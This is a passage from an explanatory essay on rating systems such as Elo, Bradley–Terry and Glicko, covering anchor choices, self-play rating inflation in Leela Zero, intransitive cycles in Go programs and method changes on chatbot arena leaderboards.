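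In a fit with an anchor, the newcomer causes no such shift. If Ben is the anchor at 1500, Anna stays at 1620 and Clara at 1309 when Dora arrives. The rating of any unchanged model except the anchor can still move if the newcomer plays several of the old models, because those games are new evidence about the gaps between the old models, just as Clara's win over Anna was. The rating can rise or fall, and when the Bradley–Terry model holds, these movements get smaller as results accumulate.

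Real votes don't follow the rating model exactly, so the gaps also depend somewhat on which models are in the pool. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) studied the reverse case, in which a model leaves. Starting with about 57,000 Arena votes on 64 models, they deleted every vote involving one model, 6.2 percent of the total, and repeated the fit. Of the remaining models, 28 changed rank, one of them by ten places. Recentring cannot change the order, so the lost comparisons caused these moves. This was a worst case, because they removed the model they predicted would have the most influence. Even so, only about 1.5 percent of all pairs of models swapped places.

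### Players whose strength changes

A human's rating shouldn't pool a lifetime of games, because results at age 12 are a poor guide to play at 30. Elo's update makes old results fade at the same rate for everyone with the same K. In the 1990s, the statistician Mark Glickman improved on it with Glicko, which also stores each rating's standard error, called the rating deviation (RD). The RD shrinks as a player's results come in and grows while the player is inactive. After t periods without games, it becomes √(RD² + c²t), where c reflects how quickly players' strength tends to change.

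The RD in effect gives each player their own K. A newcomer with an RD of 350 who beats an equal opponent of precisely known strength gains 175 points, while a regular player with an RD of 50 gains 7 for the same win. Glicko also gives less weight to results against opponents whose own ratings are uncertain. An underrated newcomer therefore rises quickly while taking fewer points from established players.

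Glicko still works forwards in time and never revises an old rating. In 2008 Coulom, who wrote BayesElo, published Whole-History Rating, which revises old ratings. It represents each player's strength as a curve over time and fits all the curves to all the games at once, combining the Bradley–Terry probability of the results with a penalty for rapid changes. If a junior returns from a year away and starts beating everyone, the method estimates a gradual climb during the missing year. It may also raise its estimate of opponents who did well against the junior just before the break.

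If the penalty is large enough to prevent any change in strength, each curve becomes a flat line and the method reduces to an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. The flat line is correct for a frozen model, so whoever maintains the rating list can pool the model's games from every year, provided playing conditions stay comparable. After 10,000 games against equally strong opponents, a pooled rating has a standard error of about 3.5 points, while a running rating with K = 32 still fluctuates by about 53 points.

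### Arena's changes of method

Chatbot Arena began with the running update, and its ratings varied considerably. Chiang and colleagues describe trying to find a value of K low enough for stability and high enough for new models to rise quickly. As a workaround, they shuffled the votes into 1,000 random orders and ran the update on each. This gave stable ratings, but the confidence intervals were too wide because they included random variation from the running update as well as the real uncertainty in the votes.

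In December 2023, LMSYS replaced its Elo updates with a Bradley–Terry fit, which chess federations in Elo's day could not use because they had to update ratings by hand. LMSYS had all its votes in one place, more than 130,000 by then, and most of its models were frozen. The new ratings were very close to the old averages and ranked the models in nearly the same order, so the main gain was in the confidence intervals. LMSYS also put the March version of GPT-4 back online to find out why it had rated higher than the June version. It was still doing well after 1,000 new votes. This counts against the idea that it had merely benefited from the voters or opponents of its time, though 1,000 votes is not many.

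On 23 July 2025 Arena changed the fit again, weighting each battle in inverse proportion to how often its two models meet, because new models have few votes and retired ones can collect no more. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, this would leave the ratings the same on average and only make them less precise. When a model does better against some opponents than its rating implies, the weights also change its rating. The eight games between Anna, Ben and Clara are an extreme example. Without weights, Ben is rated 74 points above Clara. If each pair of players gets equal total weight, Clara's single win over Anna counts as much as all four of her games with Ben, and she moves 40 points ahead of him.

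Arena also stopped using bootstrapping to calculate confidence intervals. Bootstrapping redraws the votes at random many times, refits the ratings to each sample and measures how much they vary. Arena now uses a formula based on the central limit theorem, which gives nearly identical intervals with far less computing. The new weights still widened the intervals, and more models ended up sharing a rank.

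Votes on models that have left the list stay in the calculation because they help measure the models still on it. Retiring a model therefore need not cause the reshuffling that Oyarhoseini and colleagues found when they deleted a model's votes. Other changes to the data do move ratings. In July 2025 Arena tightened its filter for frequently repeated prompts. The filter removes about 10 percent of submitted votes.

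In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had turned into battles partway through. These voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to the fit so that neither would count towards a model's strength. It also planned to add such votes from the previous two months, and warned that the scores of models active in that period might shift slightly.

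## Fixing the scale to reference players

Game results determine the gaps between ratings but not their overall level, because adding a constant to every rating leaves the gaps unchanged, a property called shift invariance. For example, if Ben is rated 1500, Anna is at 1620 and Clara at 1309, and if Ben is rated 0, Anna is at 120 and Clara at −191. Both sets of ratings fit the games equally well, and playing more games would not help to choose between them, so whoever keeps the list has to set the level by convention.

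People often overlook the convention because their software supplies one. *Arena-Rank*, the open-source package behind the leaderboards of Arena (formerly LMArena), includes a short example that sets no anchor. Using votes from 2025, the example puts Gemini 2.5 Pro first, at 1124. On Arena's live list of November 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had dropped to 95th place, but its rating was much higher than 1124. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small model well below it on the list, was rated 1305. Most of the difference comes from the level at which each scale was fixed.

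Matching the levels of two lists would not make their points comparable either. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) rated story-writing models at successive stages of training, once with the AI judge that had guided the training and once with a larger reference judge. They warn that the two sets of ratings do not share a numerical scale, so a model with 800 points under both judges has not necessarily done equally well with both.

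### Swedish chess players

SSDF wanted its ratings set at a level that chess players would recognise. Laight (1999) quotes the association's account of its method in *Chess Tiger*, a post on a computer-chess forum. A rating program applied Elo's formulas to each computer's score and the average rating of its opponents. The association then used its several hundred games between computers and people to set the level of the whole list.

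A program can get a rating on the human scale without playing humans. Suppose the rating gaps between three chess programs, Anna, Ben and Clara, are known, and only Ben has played humans, scoring 50 percent against club players rated 1700. Ben's rating is then 1700, and the gaps put Anna at 1820 and Clara at 1509. These last two ratings depend on the gaps being accurate.

SSDF had to revise its level repeatedly, each time downwards. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, it lowered the list by 49 points and then another 23 in 1985, about 20 in 1986, 3 in 1987, 18 in 1988, about 70 in 1989 and 100 in 2000. These cuts total about 280 points, so a graph of the top rating on each list as first published would understate the machines' gains between 1985 and 2000 by about that much.

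Thoralf Karlsson, SSDF's chairman, explained the cut of 2000 in a statement that Sonas (2003) reproduces in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*. The rating level had not changed since the summer of 1991 and was based on 337 tournament games against Swedish players between 1987 and 1991. SSDF had sometimes discarded older games because it believed people were getting better at exploiting the programs' weaknesses, but for many years it had been unable to play new games against people. If the 337 games were roughly even, they fixed the level with a standard error of about 19 points, which was precise enough for the machines that played them. But the best programs of 2000 were linked to those machines only through nine years of games between computers.

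By then the top ratings looked suspicious. In December 1999 a program called Chess Tiger was rated 2696 on the list, and Laight pointed out that only 11 people had a higher FIDE rating. Robert Hyatt, another forum member, replied that monkeys who played only other monkeys could also have ratings over 2800.

Karlsson wrote that the best programs were clearly not doing as well against people as the list implied. He thought the cause might be the difference between Swedish and international ratings, people's growing skill against computers, or a "spreading effect" in lists where computers play only each other. SSDF looked at recent games between computers and internationally rated players, found that its list was about 100 points too high, and subtracted 100 from every rating.

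The evidence for that figure was thin. Sonas says the figure came from about 100 games that computers played between 1997 and 2000 against people whose average FIDE rating was below 2400. Karlsson also had to guess at the effect of hardware, because some of the computers in those games differed from SSDF's. Even if the games were evenly matched, the standard error would be about 35 points, so the right correction could easily have been 50 points or 150.

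The cause matters too, because subtracting a constant corrects the ratings only if they are all too high by the same amount. Suppose the list correctly rated a machine from 1990 at 2000 points, but rated a machine from ten years later at 2700 when its results against people would have given it 2600. Subtracting 100 points from both corrects the newer machine but leaves the older one 100 points too low. The gap between them should be 600 points, not 700. SSDF had a similar problem with foreign ratings. It put American ratings about 50 points above Swedish ones (its estimate around 1995 had been 150), but thought the difference might be larger below 2000 and smaller above. If so, no single constant could convert one scale into the other.

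Sonas believed the list was drifting upwards again by 2003. The top programs were rated about 200 points above those of three years earlier, but computers' results against people had improved by only 62 points from 1998–2000 to 2001–2003. The comparison is rough because the opponents and programs changed, but it suggests that the gaps between the programs' ratings were too wide. If so, SSDF would have had to keep lowering the list as long as the programs kept improving.

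### Old Go programs and two professionals

Silver and colleagues wanted to place AlphaGo Zero on the rating scale from their 2016 paper on the original AlphaGo, so they held four older programs, AlphaGo Fan, Crazy Stone, Pachi and GnuGo, at their ratings from that paper. This fixed both the level of the scale and the gaps between the four programs. If new results disagree with one of those gaps, for example by suggesting that Crazy Stone is closer to AlphaGo Fan than the earlier tournament indicated, the fit can only adjust the other players' ratings.

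All four anchors were far weaker than AlphaGo Zero. The strongest, AlphaGo Fan, was rated 3,144, which is 2,041 points below AlphaGo Zero's 5,185 and corresponds to odds of more than 120,000 to one. The estimate of this gap depends on the programs in between: AlphaGo Lee was 595 points above AlphaGo Fan, AlphaGo Master 1,119 above AlphaGo Lee, and AlphaGo Zero 327 above AlphaGo Master. Fixing the anchors' ratings does not check whether these three differences are accurate.

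Silver and colleagues also included two matches against professionals, AlphaGo Fan's against the European champion Fan Hui and AlphaGo Lee's against Lee Sedol. They explain that AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high because its versions had played so much against each other. But a short match links the ratings to the human scale only imprecisely. AlphaGo Lee won 4–1, which corresponds to a gap of 241 points with a standard error of nearly 200. Lee Sedol also had two hours for his moves, while the programs' tournament allowed five seconds a move, so the fit assumes that AlphaGo Lee was equally strong at both speeds. Neither match involved AlphaGo Master or AlphaGo Zero, so the human results don't directly measure the last 1,446 points.

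### A chatbot held at 1114

LMArena anchors its scale to a single chatbot, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct v0.1, an open model from the French company Mistral. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, from July 2025, explains that LMArena sets this model's rating to 1114 each time it calculates the leaderboard. LMArena first estimates the gaps between all the models, then adds the same constant to every rating so that Mixtral's is 1114.

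Arena probably still does this. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that its changelog has recorded every change of method since July 2025, and the changelog showed no change of anchor as of 26 October 2026. Mixtral was still on the list in November 2026, ranked 360th of 427. This evidence is indirect, because Arena's overview gives ratings only for selected models and Mixtral is not one of them. If the anchor is unchanged, the leader, rated 1527, is 413 points above Mixtral and should score about 91.5 percent against it.

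LMArena used the anchor to plot models' ratings over time, and wrote that it makes scores from different periods comparable. This is true of the overall level, since adding a hundred strong models cannot push down all the other models' ratings, as it would if the average were fixed. But Mixtral's line is flat by definition. If visitors start asking harder questions and Mixtral does worse on them than its old rivals, its rating stays at 1114 and theirs go up. The graph would then show many unchanged models improving at once, and a reader could only guess that the anchor was responsible.

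LMArena also drew separate graphs for coding, creative writing and other categories, with Mixtral at 1114 in each. A model rated 1400 for coding and 1350 for creative writing is therefore further ahead of Mixtral in coding, but it is not necessarily better at coding than at creative writing, because Mixtral may be weaker at coding.

A single anchor also has no margin of error, because its rating is set rather than estimated. The uncertainty about its strength is instead included in every other model's rating. If chance has made Mixtral's results 10 points too good relative to the rest of the pool, every other rating is 10 points too low, but the gaps between those models are unaffected. Two leading models can therefore have wide margins of error when measured from a distant anchor, even though the gap between them is known quite precisely.

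Mixtral's weights are public, so anyone can run the same model years later. That makes it a better anchor than a commercial chatbot that its owner can change without notice. But the way a company runs a model can affect its answers even when the weights stay the same. Arena lists Llama 3.1 405B twice, at two levels of numerical precision, although the two entries were only three places apart in November 2026. Arena also gave separate entries to different hosts' versions of the image generator Seedream 4, and in August 2026 it replaced the scores of two other image models with scores from their developer's own service.

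A change of host mainly affects a model's own rating for most entries, but for an anchor it shifts every other model's rating. If a cheaper way of running Mixtral, the anchor, made it 30 points weaker, a fit to new votes alone would put every other model 30 points higher. Arena's fit also includes the old votes, so the rise would be smaller, but it would look just like progress.

Retiring a reference model causes a different problem. If Arena retired Mixtral, its old votes would keep it in the fit at 1114, but new models could be linked to it only through a chain of other models, with some error at each link.

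### Twenty stored opponents

Lin and Lensenmayer (2026), in *JP-TL-Bench*, avoid most of these problems by storing their anchor models' translations. Their benchmark rates AI systems on translation between Japanese and English. Each new model translates 70 texts, and a judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares each translation with those of 20 anchors. These 1,400 judgments cost about $7 and usually take 10 to 30 minutes. A Bradley–Terry fit then combines them with about 14,000 stored judgments between the anchors. Each fit includes only one new model, so later models cannot change an earlier model's score.

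Lin and Lensenmayer freeze the anchors' translations and their results against each other, whereas DeepMind froze ratings. The 20 anchors' ratings can still move slightly from one fit to the next, because the newcomer's results are also evidence about them. The zero point moves too, since it is the average rating of all 21 models in the fit. A newcomer 1,050 points above the anchors' average raises the overall average by 50, so its rating is 1,000. Every newcomer's rating is likewise about 5 percent smaller than its distance from the anchors' average, so the moving zero point should not change the newcomers' order. The benchmark then converts the rating to a score between 0 and 10.

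From nearly 200 models, Lin and Lensenmayer picked 20 anchors whose win rates were spread fairly evenly from about 2 to 96 percent. Most new models therefore face several opponents of about their own strength.

Newer models have already reached the top of this range. Two previews of Google's Gemini 3 won 97.5 and 97.3 percent of their comparisons from English into Japanese, against 96.6 percent for the best anchor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 34 texts and 20 anchors, there are 680 comparisons in that direction, so the previews lost about 17 and 18, a difference of one judgment. For a model 100 points above the best anchor, the published scores imply that nearly two-thirds of the statistical information would come from the top two anchors, which account for only 140 of the 1,400 judgments. The standard error would be about 26 points, compared with 9 if all twenty anchors were as strong as the model.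 Both standard errors are too low, because the 1,400 judgments cover only 70 translations by the model, and one bad translation can lose to many anchors at once.

The judge model can be retired or served differently, even though the stored translations stay fixed. Scores are comparable only if the anchor set, the judge and its settings, and the rating software all stay the same. If Google withdrew Gemini 2.5 Flash, Lin and Lensenmayer would need another judge to repeat the 14,000 comparisons between anchors. This would cost only about $66 at their reported rate, but the new judge might have different preferences, in which case the old and new scores would not match. They give their anchor sets version numbers and warn that scores from different major versions are not directly comparable.

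The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, may also be biased, since it is one of the anchors and language models tend to rate their own answers and those of related models higher. In spot checks, human reviewers also preferred translations by Gemini models, which suggests that those models are good, but does not show that the judge measures their lead accurately.

### Weak, strong and multiple anchors

An anchor is most useful when it both wins and loses games against the newcomer. The table shows how many games a newcomer would need against a single anchor to measure the rating gap between them with a standard error of 20 points, assuming there are no draws and the logistic curve is exactly right.

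| Newcomer's lead over the anchor | Anchor's expected score | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 300 |
| 200 | 24% | 410 |
| 400 | 9.1% | 910 |
| 800 | 1.0% | 7,700 |
| 1,200 | 0.1% | 76,000 |

At 413 points below the leader, Mixtral would still be a usable opponent, though it would need about three times as many votes as an equally rated one. If the gap grew by another 400 points, direct comparison would be impractical. An anchor near the top needs far fewer votes, but in a fast-moving field it soon falls behind. The strongest chatbots also tend to be commercial services, which their owners can alter or withdraw, so the models that are easiest to preserve are often too weak to test the leaders well.

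Using several anchors makes the level less dependent on any one of them. If a list-keeper holds the average of 20 anchors fixed and one becomes 40 points weaker, every other rating rises by only 2 points. The list-keeper can also see the change because the weakened anchor falls behind the other 19, a comparison that isn't possible with a single anchor.

Several anchors can also reveal a change in the size of the gaps between ratings, just as a thermometer maker needs both the freezing and boiling points of water to set the size of a degree. Suppose Mixtral is fixed at 1114 and a better model beats it 76 percent of the time, which puts that model at 1314. Later, a more discerning group of voters prefers the better model 80 percent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 241 points. The better model's rating then rises to 1355, even though neither model has changed and Mixtral's rating is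 still fixed.

The leaderboard's maintainers could hold both models at their old ratings, but the 200-point gap would then predict a 76 percent win rate for the higher-rated model, which actually wins 80 percent of the time. Or they could shrink all the new gaps by 17 percent, which would bring this one back to 200 points, but a 400-point lead would then mean odds of 16 to one instead of ten to one. If the results between the same two models change with the voters, no choice of anchors can keep both the old ratings and the old meaning of a point.

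## Inflation when programs are rated against their own relatives

Rating gaps can also mislead because of the choice of opponents. A program that learns by playing itself often gets a self-play rating, which is calculated from games between its successive versions. These ratings tend to rise faster than the program's results against other opponents improve.

Leela Zero, a volunteer Go project, had this problem in 2018. Its scale started at 0 for random play, and each new version's rating was its predecessor's rating plus the difference estimated from a match between them. By August the ratings had passed 12,000, while AlphaGo Zero's published rating was 5,185. In *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*, a Go player, chut, asked how strong 12,000 was in human terms. The 7,000-point difference doesn't show which program was better, because the two scales weren't calibrated against each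 other.

### ELF v0 as a fixed opponent

In May 2018 Facebook (2018) released ELF OpenGo, a Go program that had beaten Leela Zero by 198 games to 2. According to *ELF OpenGo*, the paper about it, the program also won all 20 of its games against top professionals. ELF's networks could run in Leela Zero's software, so Leela Zero's volunteers could match ELF's first network, ELF v0, against successive versions of Leela Zero. ELF v0 was frozen, so its rating should have stayed the same.

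Uberdude, another forum member, collected the results in chut's thread. ELF's estimated rating was its Leela opponent's rating plus the gap implied by the score. On 29 July, for example, ELF won 72.5 percent of its games against a Leela version rated 11,806, which implies a gap of 168 points and a rating of 11,974.

| Date (2018) | Leela version | Leela's rating | ELF's wins | ELF's estimated rating | ELF's lead |
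|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 130 or 131 | 10,730 | 93% | 11,198 | 468 |
| 5 May | 136 | 10,959 | 94% | 11,444 | 485 |
| 20 May | 141 | 11,185 | 90% | 11,560 | 375 |
| 27 June | 151 or 152 | 11,566 or 11,609 | unknown | 11,886 | 320 or 277 |
| 29 July | 157 | 11,806 | 72.5% | 11,974 | 168 |
| 30 July | 159 | 11,844 | 79.5% | 12,080 | 236 |
| 16 August | 166 | 12,065 | 74.0% | 12,247 | 182 |
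| 25 August | 172 | 12,236 | 69.7% | 12,382 | 146 |

Between the first row and the last, Leela's rating rose by 1,506 points and ELF's rose by 1,184, although ELF had not changed. Taken literally, ELF's ratings mean that ELF v0 in August would beat the identical ELF v0 of May about 900 times for every loss. ELF's lead over Leela shrank from 468 points to 146, so Leela's real gain against ELF was 322 points, or 21 percent of the gain on Leela's own scale.

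If each match had about 400 games, as Leela's own test matches did, the standard error of the 322 points is about 39, and the real share was probably between 16 and 27 percent. The share could be lower against other opponents, because Leela trained partly on games generated by ELF networks and may have become especially good against ELF.

In early May, the ratings implied that Leela would draw level with ELF at a rating of 11,198. At a rating of 11,844, Leela was still losing four out of five games to ELF. Uberdude extrapolated from ELF's shrinking lead and estimated that Leela would catch up at about 13,000.

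### Lucky promotions

Part of the inflation came from Leela Zero's rule for promoting new versions. The rule, much like AlphaGo Zero's, required a new version to score at least 55 percent against the current one over about 400 games. An equally strong version passes by luck about once in 39 tries, and its rating then rises by at least 35 points. The project discards an equally strong version that happens to score 45 percent, so unlucky results never lower the scale to offset the gains from lucky ones, and those gains accumulate.

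The table shows how this works out for a 400-game match, assuming that the games are independent.

| New version's real lead | Chance of passing | Average points added if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% | 41 |
| 8 | 7% | 42 |
| 20 | 21% | 44 |
| 35 | 52% | 48 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 100 |

Unless a new version is much stronger than the old one, the points added after a pass depend very little on how much stronger it really is. The bias does not affect large improvements, but these were rare.

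In *LZ's progression* (2018), a forum member called moha imagined an extreme case in which a bug made every version play at random, yet the rating graph still climbed. Another member, Vargo, expected the climb to be too slow to matter, but moha replied that it would continue at a steady rate, since each new version would have the same chance of passing by luck. At 41 points per pass and one pass in 39 matches, the rating would rise by about one point per match.

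ez4u, in *LZ's progression*, called the graph "just cute PR" and suggested testing versions from further apart. Vargo had already begun. He listed eleven successive promotions between 18 April and 14 May, with scores between 54 and 59 percent. Multiplying the odds predicted that the last version would beat the first in 93 percent of games, a gap of 456 points. In a direct match of 100 games it won 78, which gives a gap of 220 points with a standard error of 42.

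Selection alone could have caused the difference. If each of the eleven versions was really 20 points better than its predecessor, the total would be the 220 points that Vargo found. The table shows that versions with a 20-point lead receive 44 points on average when they pass, close to the actual average of 41.

### Learning to beat a predecessor

The other cause is specialisation. In this kind of training, a new version learns from games that earlier versions played against themselves. It sees the positions they tend to reach and the mistakes they tend to make, so it may improve more against its predecessor than against other programs. Bill Spight, a Go player who had once designed a rating system, suggested in chut's thread that Leela's versions kept improving at the same skills while sharing weaknesses that ELF could exploit.

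ELF's results alone can't separate specialisation from selection. If each new version had been only 8 points better than the last, lucky promotions could have inflated the ratings fivefold. Vargo's match helps because the promotion luck is the same whether the final opponent is an old Leela or ELF. His eleven promotions added 456 points to the scale and brought a real gain of 220 against an old relative. Between 4 and 20 May the scale rose by almost the same amount, 455 points, but Leela gained only 93 on ELF. Specialisation would produce this difference, but the evidence is weak because the two periods only partly overlap and the gap between 220 and 93 is only about twice its standard error.

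Chess provides some evidence that doesn't depend on promotion matches. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 training* (2018) describes how the project behind the chess program Lc0 tested each new network quickly and then continued training whatever the result. Luck could therefore move the self-play rating down as well as up. Between networks 21,600 and 21,900, the self-play rating fell a long way, while results against other engines improved or stayed level. In a forum exchange (Ellis and MathAndreas, 2018), MathAndreas blamed the errors that build up when each network plays only the one before it. If each link has a standard error of 17 points, 300 links have a combined standard error of nearly 300 points.

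Without selection, errors of this kind should cancel on average. But the Leela Chess Zero FAQ warns that self-play tends to exaggerate gains compared with play against other engines. This suggests specialisation, though the FAQ gives no figures. It also says that one network could beat every other network and still do worse than they do against other engines.

DeepMind included two human matches in AlphaGo's ratings to offset what Silver and colleagues called "self-play bias", but did not estimate the size of this bias. MathAndreas estimated Leela Zero's inflation at about a factor of three, compared with the factor of five in the ELF matches.

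### Chess computers against people

Chess players had raised a similar objection long before programs taught themselves. In *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, Tomic (2000) argued that the Swedish list rated the best programs too high by human standards and the worst too low. If so, the gaps between programs' ratings were too wide, and SSDF's cut to the ratings later that year could not correct them.

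Tomic's explanation was that the programs all had much the same strengths, such as short-range tactics and prepared openings, and the same weakness in strategy. If two programs differ mainly in how far ahead they look, the one that looks further has an advantage in almost every game. People differ in many more ways, so an advantage in one skill counts for less. Tomic compared this to walking, where two one-unit steps in the same direction take a walker 2 units from the start, but one step north and one step east take the walker only about 1.4 units away. The analogy does not prove the explanation, because playing strength need not combine the way distances do.

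He proposed replacing the 400 in the Elo formula with a number between 200 and 300, whichever best fitted the results against people, and recalculating the list. With 300, a score of 76 percent would mean a gap of 150 points instead of 200. The new ratings might predict results against people better, but anyone applying the ordinary formula to them would underestimate how often the stronger computer beats the weaker one.

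In 2003 Sonas estimated that better hardware had been adding about 40 points a year to the top of the Swedish list and better software about 30. If those gains had carried over to games against people, computers would have been gaining about 70 points a year on them, which he wrote was "clearly not happening". A computer that searches 17 moves ahead covers everything that one searching 15 moves ahead does, and more, but the extra two moves matter less against a person who looks much less far ahead. Programmers could also play thousands of games against older programs and find weaknesses in their prepared openings, which would help little against people.

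Sonas's own figures only partly support him. Computers' performance against people rose from 2444 in 1995–1997 to 2647 in 1998–2000, then by another 62 points by 2001–2003. That is 68 points a year followed by 21, or 44 a year overall. Computers did unusually well in the middle period, so the overall rate is probably the fairest of the three, and it suggests that the list overstated progress by about 60 percent. Some of that may not be inflation, since people were also learning how to play against computers.

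### Cycles

Ratings can inflate even without luck if the versions form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 55 percent of games. In Uberdude's example from Go, A is good at reading ladders (long chases across the board), B is good at capturing races, and C has the best overall judgement. If training produces C, then B, then A, then something like C again, every version beats the one before it. The self-play rating rises by 105 points in each cycle, even though the program ends up playing much as it did at the start.

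Such results are called intransitive, and no set of ratings can describe them. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues proved in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) that ratings can match a set of win probabilities exactly only if the gaps around every group of three players add up to zero. Around this cycle they add up to 105. Ratings fitted to all the results would be equal for A, B and C, and would predict 50 percent for every game. In rock-paper-scissors, where each choice always beats one of the others, equal ratings don't help predict the result.

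Balduzzi and colleagues also examined a real cycle among the Go program Zen and two variants of AlphaGo, one using its value network, which judges positions, and the other using its policy network, which suggests moves. Their results compare with the Elo predictions as follows.

| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value variant against policy variant | 70% | 41% |
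| Policy variant against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value variant | 60% | 42% |

Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

When results are intransitive, ratings also depend on how many similar players are in the pool. Suppose rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, each three times out of four. All three have the same rating. If a second, identical scissors player joins and everyone plays everyone equally often, rock moves 44 points above scissors and 88 above paper, although paper still beats rock just as often. A list that includes many versions of one program therefore favours any player that does well against that family.

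Cycles can occur even when one of the players is superhuman, although researchers had hoped they would matter less among very strong players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program only to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, and let it consult a copy of KataGo's network while it learned. The new program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman. It lured KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. Yet most amateurs beat the new program, even though professionals beat amateurs and KataGo beats professionals.

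A win rate of 97 percent corresponds to a lead of about 600 points. The attacking program would rank as the strongest Go player in the world if it were rated only on games against KataGo, but below most amateurs if it were rated on games against them. The result shows that a program with a very high self-play rating can have a weakness that an amateur could learn to exploit. It doesn't show that cycles are common among ordinary programs, because Wang and colleagues searched for this weakness deliberately.

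Rating gaps can fail to add up even when there is no cycle. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games are mostly transitive but not additive, so Elo can rank players correctly but get the gaps between them wrong. A forum member, dfan, gave an example in *LZ's progression*. Alice picks a random number from 1 to 100, Bob from 51 to 150 and Carol from 101 to 200, and the highest number wins. Bob scores 87.5 percent against Alice, and Carol scores the same against Bob. From these results, the Elo formula predicts that Carol will score 98 percent against Alice, but Carol always wins. Adding the gaps underestimates the difference between Carol and Alice, whereas in Leela's case it overestimated the difference.

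### Testing against older versions and outsiders

A direct match is the simplest check on a chain of rating estimates. Spight, in *LZ's progression*, argued that the way to find out how often version K beats version A is to have them play each other, unless K would win nearly every game. Playing each candidate against the previous three or four versions would also detect short cycles, in which each version beats the one before it but the last loses to the first. Neither test reveals a weakness that the whole family shares.

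*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which introduced KataGo, used a more thorough method. It tested roughly every fifth Leela Zero network from number 30 to 225, with about 45 games between every pair fewer than 35 versions apart. KataGo versions then played randomly chosen Leela networks, most often evenly matched ones because those games are the most informative. ELF played against both programs. The ratings came from a single fit to about 21,000 games. These games were separate from Leela's promotion matches, so lucky wins in those matches could not inflate the ratings. But all three programs had learned by the same general method, so they might still share weaknesses.

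Luck can also affect which version is chosen as the best. KataGo's later public training run keeps rating games separate from training games, and at one count KataGo reported 1.28 million rating games and 59.7 million training games. According to lightvector in *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, the run picks the strongest network by subtracting two standard deviations from each network's estimated rating and taking the highest result. A new network with a few lucky wins has a large standard deviation, so it rarely comes first. In March 2026 KataGo also added a strong network from outside the run to its rating games.

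An outside opponent such as ELF v0 exposes specialisation, but the result depends on which opponent the testers choose. Laskos (2018), in *Leela doesn't obey well the Elo curve set by regular engines*, noticed that Lc0 did worse than expected against weaker engines, often failing to win games it should have won. Its rating would therefore be lower on a list full of weak engines than on one full of strong ones. The outside opponent may also share the tested program's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues' attacking program, trained only against KataGo, also won some games against Leela Zero and ELF, although *Adversarial policies in Go* reports a win rate of only 3.5 percent against ELF.

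Varied opponents are a better safeguard, provided they keep playing. In January 2021 Coulom reconnected his program Crazy Stone to CGOS, a server where Go programs play each other, with the same network and hardware as in 2018. The old entry was rated 4065 and the new one 3618, according to his discussion with the server's maintainer in Yamashita's *CGOS source on github* (2021). Coulom suspected that the new rating was lower because an older generation of programs had disappeared. Those programs had easily beaten the much weaker GNU Go and easily lost to neural-network programs, and the two large rating gaps added up to a very large one. Neural-network programs that played GNU Go directly could not reach ratings as high.

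Yamashita had seen the same effect in shogi, or Japanese chess. He rated Ichiyo Shimizu, the leading woman professional, at 1578 based on all her games but only 1286 based on her games against men. Most women's games were against other women, so few results linked the two groups.

Merging Crazy Stone's two entries produced a combined rating of 3778 but hardly changed the ratings of other old programs, and Coulom concluded that the Elo model matched the data too poorly for an easy fix. David Wu, KataGo's author, pointed out that some pairs of programs played one complicated opening in as many as 30 percent of their games, and that one side consistently misplayed it. He suggested starting games from many different positions taken from professional play, with each program playing both colours. That would reduce the effect of a single opening, but not of a general weakness such as misreading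 ladders. Wu thought that having enough games between long-running programs mattered more.

Developers can also try to remove the weakness. KataGo's developer trained it on positions from the attacks, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new attacking programs still won. One beat the December 2023 version in 65 percent of games, and another beat the May 2024 version in 56 percent, even when KataGo searched very deeply. Both rates are well below the original 97 percent, so the training helped, but it did not eliminate the cycle.

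The remaining option is to change the rating model. Balduzzi and colleagues gave each player two numbers in addition to a rating. If A has a₁ and a₂, and B has b₁ and b₂, the predicted log-odds that A wins are

rating of A − rating of B + (a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)

The term in brackets can favour A over B, B over C and C over A, which ratings alone can't do. For Zen and the two AlphaGo variants, the new model picked the right favourite every time and predicted win rates of 72, 98 and 55 percent, compared with actual rates of 70, 100 and 60. Some improvement was inevitable, because the extra numbers were fitted to the same results. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) notes that the model predicts results more accurately but doesn't by itself give each player a single rating, which is a drawback for measuring progress.

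Balduzzi and colleagues' other proposal, Nash averaging, does give a single number. It finds a mixture of players that no player can beat on average, and scores everyone against that mixture. In rock-paper-scissors with two identical scissors players, the two copies share one third of the weight, so the extra copy changes nothing. The method can therefore rank the programs of one year fairly. But the best player always scores exactly zero, so a graph of the leader's score over time would be a flat line.

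## Changing voters, prompts and scoring rules in chatbot arenas

A chatbot's arena rating depends on who votes, what they ask, and how the site turns votes into ratings. All three have changed since Chatbot Arena opened in 2023, so the rating gap between two models can change even if neither model has. In chess, by contrast, the rules determine who wins, so a checkmate in 2026 is the same result as one in 1985.

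### Voters who became harder to please

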